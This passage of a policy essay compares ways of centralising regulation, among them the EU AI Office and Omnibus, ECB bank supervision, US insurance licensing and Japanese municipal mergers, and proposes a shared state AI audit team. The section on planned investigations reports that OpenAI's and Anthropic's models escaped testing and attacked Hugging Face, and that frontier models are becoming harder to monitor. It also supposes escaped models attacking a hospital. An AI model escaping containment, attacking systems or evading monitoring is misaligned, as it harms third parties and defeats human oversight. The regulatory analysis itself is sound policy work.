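| Austria | An independent national body must supervise AI used by police, border authorities and courts | Exempts many of these systems |
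| Germany | Established supervisors in areas such as finance would lose their role | Exempts certain systems provided by financial institutions |
| Netherlands | If the AI Office declined to act, nobody else could | The AI Office must reply to a national request within four months, but can still decline |
| Estonia | The AI Office should act only in cross-border cases | No such limit |
| Ireland | On large platforms, the AI Office should act only if the home country had not | No such limit |

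Poland saw technical advantages in the plan but feared that most AI supervision would end up in Brussels if a few companies kept dominating the market. Sweden worried that requests for help from the AI Office would take staff away from national work. France reserved its position, and Spain raised no objection to the main transfer. Germany objected to the breadth of the change but supported central supervision of the large platforms and of systems built by developers of the riskiest models.

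Drawing on its own experience, Ireland objected that the EU should wait until it could judge whether the still-new split of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. Waiting for evidence was a reasonable request, although Ireland also had the most to lose. Austria objected to the Commission itself, which it said could not "by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". That concern is most serious for police and court systems, where the final law keeps much of the supervision national.

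None of these governments had a veto, because the Omnibus needed only a qualified majority in the Council. They got exemptions when they objected over a particular sector, but nothing when they wanted to keep national control in general. Putting the AI Office provisions in the same package as the delay to the high-risk rules probably also limited resistance. Most governments wanted the delay adopted before August, and a long fight over the AI Office would have put that at risk. Finland warned in its comments against adding anything that could slow the law down.

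### Countries that were not ready

Supervision of the remaining AI systems depends on national authorities, which governments had to name by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the appointments, reports that most governments were behind schedule a week before that date. According to Euronews (2025), Ireland was among the few countries fully ready by that September, with some 15 authorities. Even in early 2026, Germany was suggesting a longer deadline, or a pause before the Commission took late countries to court.

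Denmark had still not settled the matter in August 2026, a year after the deadline. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that a bill to set up Danish supervision lapsed when the country held an election in March. The government expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Rules requiring companies to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot had already taken effect. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that a Dane who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The main business association also objected, because companies had to obey the rules at once but there was no authority they could ask for guidance.

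The delay strengthened the case for centralisation. The Omnibus's introduction lists late national preparations among the reasons complying with the Act had cost more than expected. A government that had not appointed anyone could not easily argue that the AI Office was taking over its work. But the AI Office does not fill the gap in Denmark, because national authorities remain responsible for most deployers.

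### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test as an AI supervisor came from attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during testing in summer 2026. Both companies volunteered some documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting. The Office asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

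Formal investigations may follow soon, but in early December the Commission itself would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that a company broke the law.

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The attack by OpenAI's models reached the real world, but the Act uses "real-world conditions" for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, and an accident does not fit that description well. Lawyers are divided on the Act's reach, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

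The incidents could also count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg. The breach would then be the developer's failure to foresee and prevent the attack on Hugging Face, rather than the attack itself. A developer must also notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends, so at least some duties begin before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases.

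The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may fall outside this duty.

A broad exemption could leave the more dangerous of two models outside the Act. Suppose one developer tests a model it already sells, another tests a stronger model it has not released, and both models escape and attack a hospital in Lyon. The Act would clearly apply to the first developer but perhaps not to the second. California's law has a similar gap. The exemption is meant to let researchers work without paperwork for every experiment, and the EU could keep most of that benefit while requiring developers to contain their tests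 and report escapes.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, some campaigners call for the Commission to use the full range of its existing powers, from evaluations to removal from the market. They note that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask for enough capacity to check those claims. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office should have adequate resources, but the ordinary budget process determines the amount.

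### Does it take a crisis? The case of bank supervision

Supporters of stronger AI supervision sometimes expect a disaster to break the political deadlock. The best European precedent for this is the transfer of bank supervision to the European Central Bank (ECB), which countries agreed in 2012 and completed in 2014. National supervisors had resisted giving up this power for decades, and their banks had spread across borders, much as AI services have.

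Even after the 2008 financial crisis, when European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros rescuing banks, the EU left bank supervision to national authorities. An expert group under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, advised in 2009 against letting the European Central Bank supervise individual banks. The EU instead created a European Banking Authority in 2011 to coordinate national supervisors. That July the new authority ran a stress test, which checks whether banks could survive a recession. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably but collapsed three months later.

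Governments changed their minds in June 2012, when Spain needed up to €100 billion to rescue its banks. Spain's government was already struggling to borrow, and borrowing more for the banks would make that harder. One solution was for the euro countries' joint rescue fund to put money directly into the banks. Germany and other creditor countries would not accept that while Spanish officials were supervising the banks. On 29 June euro-area leaders agreed that the fund could put money directly into banks once a single supervisor was in place.

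The treaty required all 27 governments to approve the transfer, including those outside the euro. They agreed in December 2012, less than six months after the summit, and the ECB took over in November 2014. Sceptical governments won concessions. Germany kept its many small savings banks under national supervision, because the ECB directly supervises only the largest banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. Britain stayed out of the scheme and obtained voting rules that stopped the euro countries from outvoting everyone else at the European Banking Authority.

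A crisis therefore helped only when it gave the countries that were paying a reason to demand control. This follows Olson's principle, since German taxpayers had little interest in funding banks that somebody else supervised. The bargain was never completed, as governments were more willing to share supervision than losses. The rescue fund has not put money directly into any bank, and governments have not agreed on the common deposit insurance that the Commission proposed in 2015.

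The new system has lasted. It began with roughly 1,000 supervisory staff and about 120 large banks, which held more than 80% of the sector's assets. Teams of ECB and national officials oversee each bank together, so the transfer kept local knowledge. Bad loans at the large banks fell from about €1 trillion to well under half that over the following decade. Economic recovery explains some of the improvement, but the ECB also pressed banks to deal with loans that national supervisors had long tolerated.

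In AI, the EU transferred powers without first suffering a disaster comparable to Spain's, although the release of ChatGPT in 2022 had alarmed legislators. It gave the Commission its powers over general-purpose models in 2024 and agreed the Omnibus in May 2026, two months before Hugging Face announced the attack. The transfer was easier than in banking, where every country already had a supervisor with staff, habits and political allies. Hardly any national authority had ever supervised a general-purpose model, so few officials were losing anything.

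A crisis therefore seems less necessary for creating an AI supervisor than for strengthening one. Governments have no joint fund to pay for damage caused by an AI model, so even a serious attack might not give them the financial reason to cooperate that they had in 2012. An attack might still persuade them to narrow the research exemption or pay for more than 36 evaluators.

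## Designing a reform that can pass and last

Most reforms meet more resistance than the EU's AI Office did, because they take power, money or status from people who can block them. Sponsors can make refusal less attractive, as Denmark did by setting a deadline for municipalities to choose partners, or encourage agreement by offering money, guaranteed seats, freedom to keep stricter rules, a trial period or an option to withdraw. Each of these tools has drawbacks. Congress threatened American insurance regulators in 1999, and Japan combined payments with a cut-off date to merge its municipalities.

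### Congress gives the states three years

In the 1990s an insurance agent who wanted to sell in ten US states needed ten licences, often with different forms and training rules. Congress had long left insurance regulation to the states, which collected the licence fees. In November 1999 Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which gave the states three years to fix the problem. If they failed, a National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers would open, and its members could get a licence in any state by paying that state's fees.

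A majority of states had to comply, which meant 29 because the law counted Washington, DC, and the territories as states. States could comply by adopting uniform licensing rules or by choosing reciprocity, under which each would license an insurance agent from another state who provided proof of a home licence, a copy of the original application and a fee. NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners, would decide whether enough states had complied, and a federal court could review its decision.

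The threat was credible because Congress did not have to vote again. Under the U.S. Code (2012), the national body would come into being automatically if the states missed the deadline. NAIC was supposed to appoint the body's seven board members. If it had not done so within two years, the seats would go to the regulators of the seven states with the most commercial insurance, and if too few of them accepted, the body would open without NAIC's oversight. State officials therefore could not stop it by refusing to take part. They also could not avoid it by complying only briefly, because the body would open two years after any lapse they failed to repair.

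The states moved quickly. NAIC had a model law ready by February 2000, and 35 legislatures had passed laws by June 2001, according to Insurance Journal's *NARAB Requirement for Licensing Reciprocity Surpassed* (2001). NAIC certified 35 jurisdictions in 2002, before the deadline, so the national body never opened.

Some evidence suggests that the threat made a difference. In 2004 NAIC helped write another model law, on how states check insurers' treatment of customers, but Congress made no threat. By March 2009 only one state had passed it, according to *Insurance Reciprocity And Uniformity* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The comparison is rough, because states also disliked that law for restricting how they could regulate. The insurance compact had no ultimatum behind it either, yet 34 states had joined by then.

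The results were uneven because the threshold counted states regardless of size. California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania were all missing in 2002, and together they made up nearly 30% of the market, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Agency Licensing Reform Battle Is Far From Complete* (2002). By March 2009 NAIC had certified 47 jurisdictions, but still not California, Florida, New York or Washington State.

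Only 17 states were checking applicants' fingerprints against national criminal records in 2009, and some of them held out for a good reason: they did not want to admit agents whom nobody had checked. *State Insurance Regulation*, a GAO review from 2002, explains that NAIC pursued reciprocity first because it expected uniform rules to take longer. Reciprocity was enough to meet the deadline, but it left in place the differences in standards that had made large states reluctant. According to NAIC's *Producer Licensing*, when an NAIC working group applied more detailed criteria in 2011, it recommended only 40 jurisdictions for certification.

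Insurance agents gained a common application form, which every state accepted from out-of-state agents by the end of 2008. But complying with licensing rules still made up about 3% of agencies' operating costs, according to industry testimony cited in *Insurance Agent Licensing* (Webel, 2013).

In January 2015 Congress replaced the threat with a law creating the national body outright. The 1999 threat could take effect without anyone's approval, but the new body needed a board of 13, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Senate could therefore block it by doing nothing. By July 2016 President Obama had named ten people, and the Senate had acted on none of them (Insurance Journal, 2016). *The 2025 Agenda* (Sinder and Jensen, 2024), written for a brokers' association that wants the body to open, reports that the Senate never confirmed any of Obama's nominees and that the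 next two administrations made even less progress. Meanwhile, some states had begun adding their own requirements again, such as exams for agents already licensed elsewhere.

Congress could use a similar ultimatum to get states to agree on a single incident report for frontier AI, with a federal rule taking effect if they did not. A threshold of 26 states would repeat the mistake of 1999, because the states could meet it without California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Congress could require California's participation without giving it a veto over reform, since its refusal would trigger the federal rule. Imposing that rule on every state would be unfair to those that had complied, so Congress could apply it only in states that had not.

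### What Japan paid for its mergers

Japan had 3,232 municipalities in 1999. Many were small and ageing, and most depended on grants from a national government that was deep in debt. The government wanted fewer and larger municipalities but left the decision to them. Nippon Foundation's *National Financial Support to Promote Municipality Mergers* sets out what they could get if they merged by 31 March 2005:

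- They could borrow 95% of the cost of projects in their merger plan, and the national government would count 70% of the repayments when it calculated their grants.
- For ten years their general grant would not fall below what the separate municipalities would have received. The extra money would then shrink over five years.
- Each former municipality brought in a subsidy of up to 20–100 million yen a year for three years, depending on its population.
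- Different parts of the new municipality could pay different tax rates for up to five years after the year of the merger.

The borrowing terms were especially generous. If a merged town built a hall for 1 billion yen, it could borrow 950 million and expect grants to cover 665 million of the repayments. Before interest, the town itself would pay 335 million yen, about a third of the price.

Municipalities that stayed separate faced cuts. *Evaluation of the fiscal effect on municipal mergers* (Hirota and Yunoue, 2016) reports that general grants fell by about 5.2 trillion yen between 1999 and 2005. Some places had relied on these grants for more than 70% of their revenue, so the mergers were only partly voluntary.

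Most municipalities waited until the last two years to merge. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the government then extended the deadline to March 2006 for those that had applied by March 2005. About 1,820 municipalities remained by 2006, and later mergers reduced the number to about 1,700.

Hirota and Yunoue examined what municipalities did just before they merged. Small municipalities in financial trouble were the most likely to merge, so they matched each merging municipality with unmerged ones that had been about as likely to merge, based on features such as population, age structure and debt. They then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

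In the year before merging, municipalities with less than half the population of their largest partner spent about 24,000 yen more per resident on construction and other investment than similar municipalities did. For a town of 5,000 people, that is 120 million yen. They also took on 15,000–19,000 yen more debt per resident. Two years earlier, before most of them had chosen partners, there was no difference. The largest partners showed no such increase. Hirota and Yunoue (2019), in *Public investment and the fiscal common pool problem on municipal mergers*, found that some of the money went on roads and public parks.

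This difference between small and large partners fits free-riding theory better than the Swedish evidence did. The national government had also required municipalities to discuss a merger for at least a year, which was sensible in itself but gave small partners time to plan projects at their neighbours' expense.

Merged municipalities used the cheap loans heavily. *Empirics of Local Public Borrowing after Amalgamation in Japan* (Miyashita and Nakazawa, 2014) reports that they owed 4.6 trillion yen on these loans by March 2012. The national government's 70% share was about 3.2 trillion yen. Not all of the debt was additional, because merged municipalities also cut back on ordinary borrowing.

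The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Notsu and Hirota (2026), in *Administrative Consolidation and the Cost of State Capacity*, followed municipal tax offices from 2000 to 2018. In the year before the legal merger, when staff were already combining records and computer systems, merging municipalities began to collect a smaller share of the tax they were owed, and the share stayed lower afterwards. The cost of running the tax offices started to fall only after the merger, but it kept falling. On balance, merged municipalities collected more tax for each yen they spent collecting it. But tax offices are a small part of municipal spending, so these savings could not justify trillions of yen in subsidised loans.

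Japan's programme succeeded in producing many mergers, but it far less clearly achieved the government's other aim of reducing public spending. A government that pays states to join an AI regulator could avoid the worst of this problem by paying only for costs that the change creates, such as moving staff and linking computer systems. Smaller payments would probably persuade fewer states to join.

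### What wins over local politicians

Local politicians' support for mergers depends on more than money. Norway's municipal reform of 2014–2020 relied mostly on local agreement, although parliament forced some mergers at the end. *Conditional support from below?* (2023) surveyed Norwegian local politicians and found more support for mergers among those who prioritised the advantages of size, and less among those who stressed local belonging, democracy and citizens' influence. Both tendencies also depended on the kind of municipality, the politician's own position and what residents thought.

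In late 2018 Norwegian researchers asked all local councillors what people in their municipality had talked about during the reform. About 40% replied in full. Councillors were more likely to support a merger if their municipality would keep the administrative and political headquarters. The gap in support between these councillors and those whose municipality would lose the headquarters was wider where people had talked a lot about jobs, services or local democracy.

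Councillors were less likely to support merging where the debate had concentrated on municipal finances. American campaigns that promised savings also did poorly. More surprisingly, councillors were more likely to support merging where people had talked a lot about local belonging. The estimated chance that a councillor supported merging was about 80% where belonging was prominent and local democracy was hardly mentioned, compared with about 40% where neither was discussed much.

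This may be consistent with the finding that councillors who valued belonging were more reluctant. An open discussion of identity may have reassured people that the new municipality would respect it. But the survey did not record whether people had raised belonging as an argument for or against merging. Councillors were also recalling debates from before parliament settled the map in 2017, and knowing the outcome may have changed how they remembered those debates.

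In a 2019 survey in municipalities that were about to merge, residents of the smaller partners preferred to join richer neighbours rather than poorer ones. The survey found no sign that residents preferred partners with similar politics.

These results suggest putting a shared office in one of the smaller members. A joint AI laboratory in Nebraska would give that state skilled jobs and some prestige, while California would lose little because it already has plenty of both. But evaluators may not want to move there. Splitting the laboratory among several states would please more politicians but reduce the savings from having one team.

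Guaranteed seats can reassure politicians who fear for their influence or their jobs. The insurance compact guarantees seats to its six largest markets. Japan let merged municipalities keep all their old councillors in office for up to two years, but this left some places paying for very large councils. Permanent seats can become harder to justify, because a state that starts among the largest markets may not stay there, and it will resist giving up its seat. Reallocating the seats every few years by a fixed formula is therefore safer.

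### Stricter local rules and trial periods

A state that already has strict rules will resist a reform that forces it to accept weaker ones. Preemption that sets only a minimum standard avoids this conflict. In the dispute over fingerprints, for example, strict states would have had less reason to reject other states' agents if Congress had required every state to check criminal records. GAO asked Congress in 2009 to find ways for every state to run such checks, and the 2015 law makes passing one a condition of joining the national body.

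Giving members too much freedom to exceed the minimum standard can undo the reform. Sinder and Jensen complain that some states now demand fingerprints from agents whose home state has already taken them. Repeating the check adds work but little protection. A joint AI regulator could let members set stricter rules on risks its common standard does not cover, but forbid them to repeat tests its own staff have done.

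Trial periods reduce the uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik described, because people can find out whether they gain before they commit. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre, although most residents had opposed the idea. Traffic fell by about a fifth, and a narrow majority in the city then voted to keep the charge, which returned permanently in 2007. Many surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and most voters there opposed the charge. They paid it when they drove in and got less of the benefit, so a trial could not persuade them that they would gain.

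Drivers in Stockholm saw the effect of the congestion charge trial within days, but an AI audit team could work for two years without a serious incident, and nobody would know whether it had prevented one. Its founders would need to agree in advance on a measure of success, such as the number of serious faults the team found that developers had missed. A short trial also makes recruitment harder, since few good evaluators will leave a secure job for an office that may close in two years.

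The founders also have to decide what happens when the trial ends. Sceptical states will find it easier to join if the reform lapses unless members renew it, but every renewal gives them a chance to demand concessions. Australia's states chose this arrangement for company law. A reform that continues unless members vote to end it will probably last longer but be harder to pass.

### Twelve states and one audit team

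Suppose that twelve states want to audit frontier models, and a good team costs $30 million a year. If the states shared a team, each state would also spend $1 million a year on liaison staff to pass on requests and explain the findings to state agencies. Twelve separate teams would cost $360 million a year (12 × $30 million), while a joint team would cost $42 million ($30 million + 12 × $1 million).

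Most of this $318 million saving is theoretical, because a small state that stayed out of a joint team would have no team.

Suppose also that the states divide the bill by population, with shares of 40%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 2% and 1%. A state with 2% of the population pays 2% of $42 million, or $0.84 million. If the largest state leaves, the total falls only to $41 million, because the team still costs $30 million and the other eleven states still need liaison staff. The remaining shares add up to 60%, so the small state now pays 2/60 of the total, or about $1.37 million, which is 63% more for the same service.

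| Arrangement | All members, $ million | Largest state, $ million | State with 2%, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | 360 | 30 | 30 |
| Joint team, shares by population | 42 | 16.8 | 0.84 |
| Joint team after the largest state leaves | 41 | 0, or 30 for its own team | 1.37 |
| Joint team, with no share above 25% | 42 | 10.5 | 1.05 |

The eleven smaller states together pay $25.2 million a year while the largest state is a member, and would pay $41 million if it left. They would therefore make large concessions to avoid paying the extra $15.8 million. If the largest state wanted gentler audits for the developers based there, it could threaten to leave and would often get its way. In practice it would have a veto, even if the agreement gave it only one vote in twelve.

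The state's threat to leave is less convincing if it would then have to pay for its own team, which would cost $13.2 million more than staying. But if the joint team publishes all its findings, the state could leave, read them for free and save its entire $16.8 million contribution.

The voting rule can ease or worsen this problem. If each state had one vote and a standard needed a two-thirds majority, the eight smallest states could pass one with only 30% of the population. The largest state would probably refuse to join on those terms. If votes were weighted by population and a standard needed two-thirds of them, the largest state would gain a formal veto in addition to its practical one, because the other eleven states would have only 60% of the votes.

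A better rule would require the support of eight states that together have more than half the population. The largest state would then need allies with at least 10% of the population to block a standard on population grounds. It could not stop a standard that nearly everyone else wanted, and a group of small states could not impose one on it.

Exit rules can weaken the threat to leave. The agreement could require two years' notice, during which the departing state would keep paying its $16.8 million a year and the others could find another member or adjust their budgets. A legislature might refuse to pay after voting to leave, and suing a state is slow, so each member could deposit a year's share when it joined and lose the deposit if it left without notice. The largest state's deposit would cover the others' extra $15.8 million for one year.

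The team could also reserve its full reports for members, so that jurisdictions could no longer benefit from them without joining. It should still send urgent warnings to everyone, because members gain little by withholding them from a neighbour.

Another option is to cap each state's share at 25%. The largest state would then pay $10.5 million and the state with 2% would pay $1.05 million. If the largest state left, the small state's bill would rise by about $0.32 million, compared with $0.53 million without the cap. In effect, the small state would pay an extra $0.21 million a year to insure against that departure. It might reasonably object to subsidising a much bigger neighbour, but it would still have a $30 million team for about a thirtieth of the price.

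These rules would not protect the team's access to models if that access depended on the largest state's laws. Each member should therefore require any developer that sells there to cooperate with the joint team, so that a developer cannot escape the audits just because its home state leaves. Strict exit rules may also deter states from joining if they expect to be unable to leave. Two years' notice and a deposit seem tolerable for an office of this size, but a ban on leaving would probably put off the states the team most needs.

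### Warning signs

Sponsors can check a draft reform for five faults before they ask anyone to vote on it.

1. **The members do not agree on the problem.** If one state wants protection from dangerous models and another wants less paperwork for developers, they may both sign and then disagree over every standard. Each should write down a recent failure that the reform would have prevented.
2. **Nobody has named a loser.** Sponsors who believe that everyone will gain have probably not asked the officials whose work would move or the taxpayers who would pay more. The rural taxpayers who helped to defeat Evansville's merger were losers of this kind.
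3. **Powers move but staff do not.** The budget and the first appointments should be in place before the new duties begin. Denmark's deepfake rules took effect before the country had an authority to enforce them.
4. **The regulator cannot get the evidence.** It needs a legal right to see test results, incident records and the models themselves. Developers may grant access voluntarily, but they can then decide which weeks and which questions an investigator may look at.
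5. **There is no rule for exit.** The text should specify how much notice a member must give, what it still owes, and who keeps the staff and the confidential files. New York and New Jersey ended up in the Supreme Court because their port agreement had no such rule.
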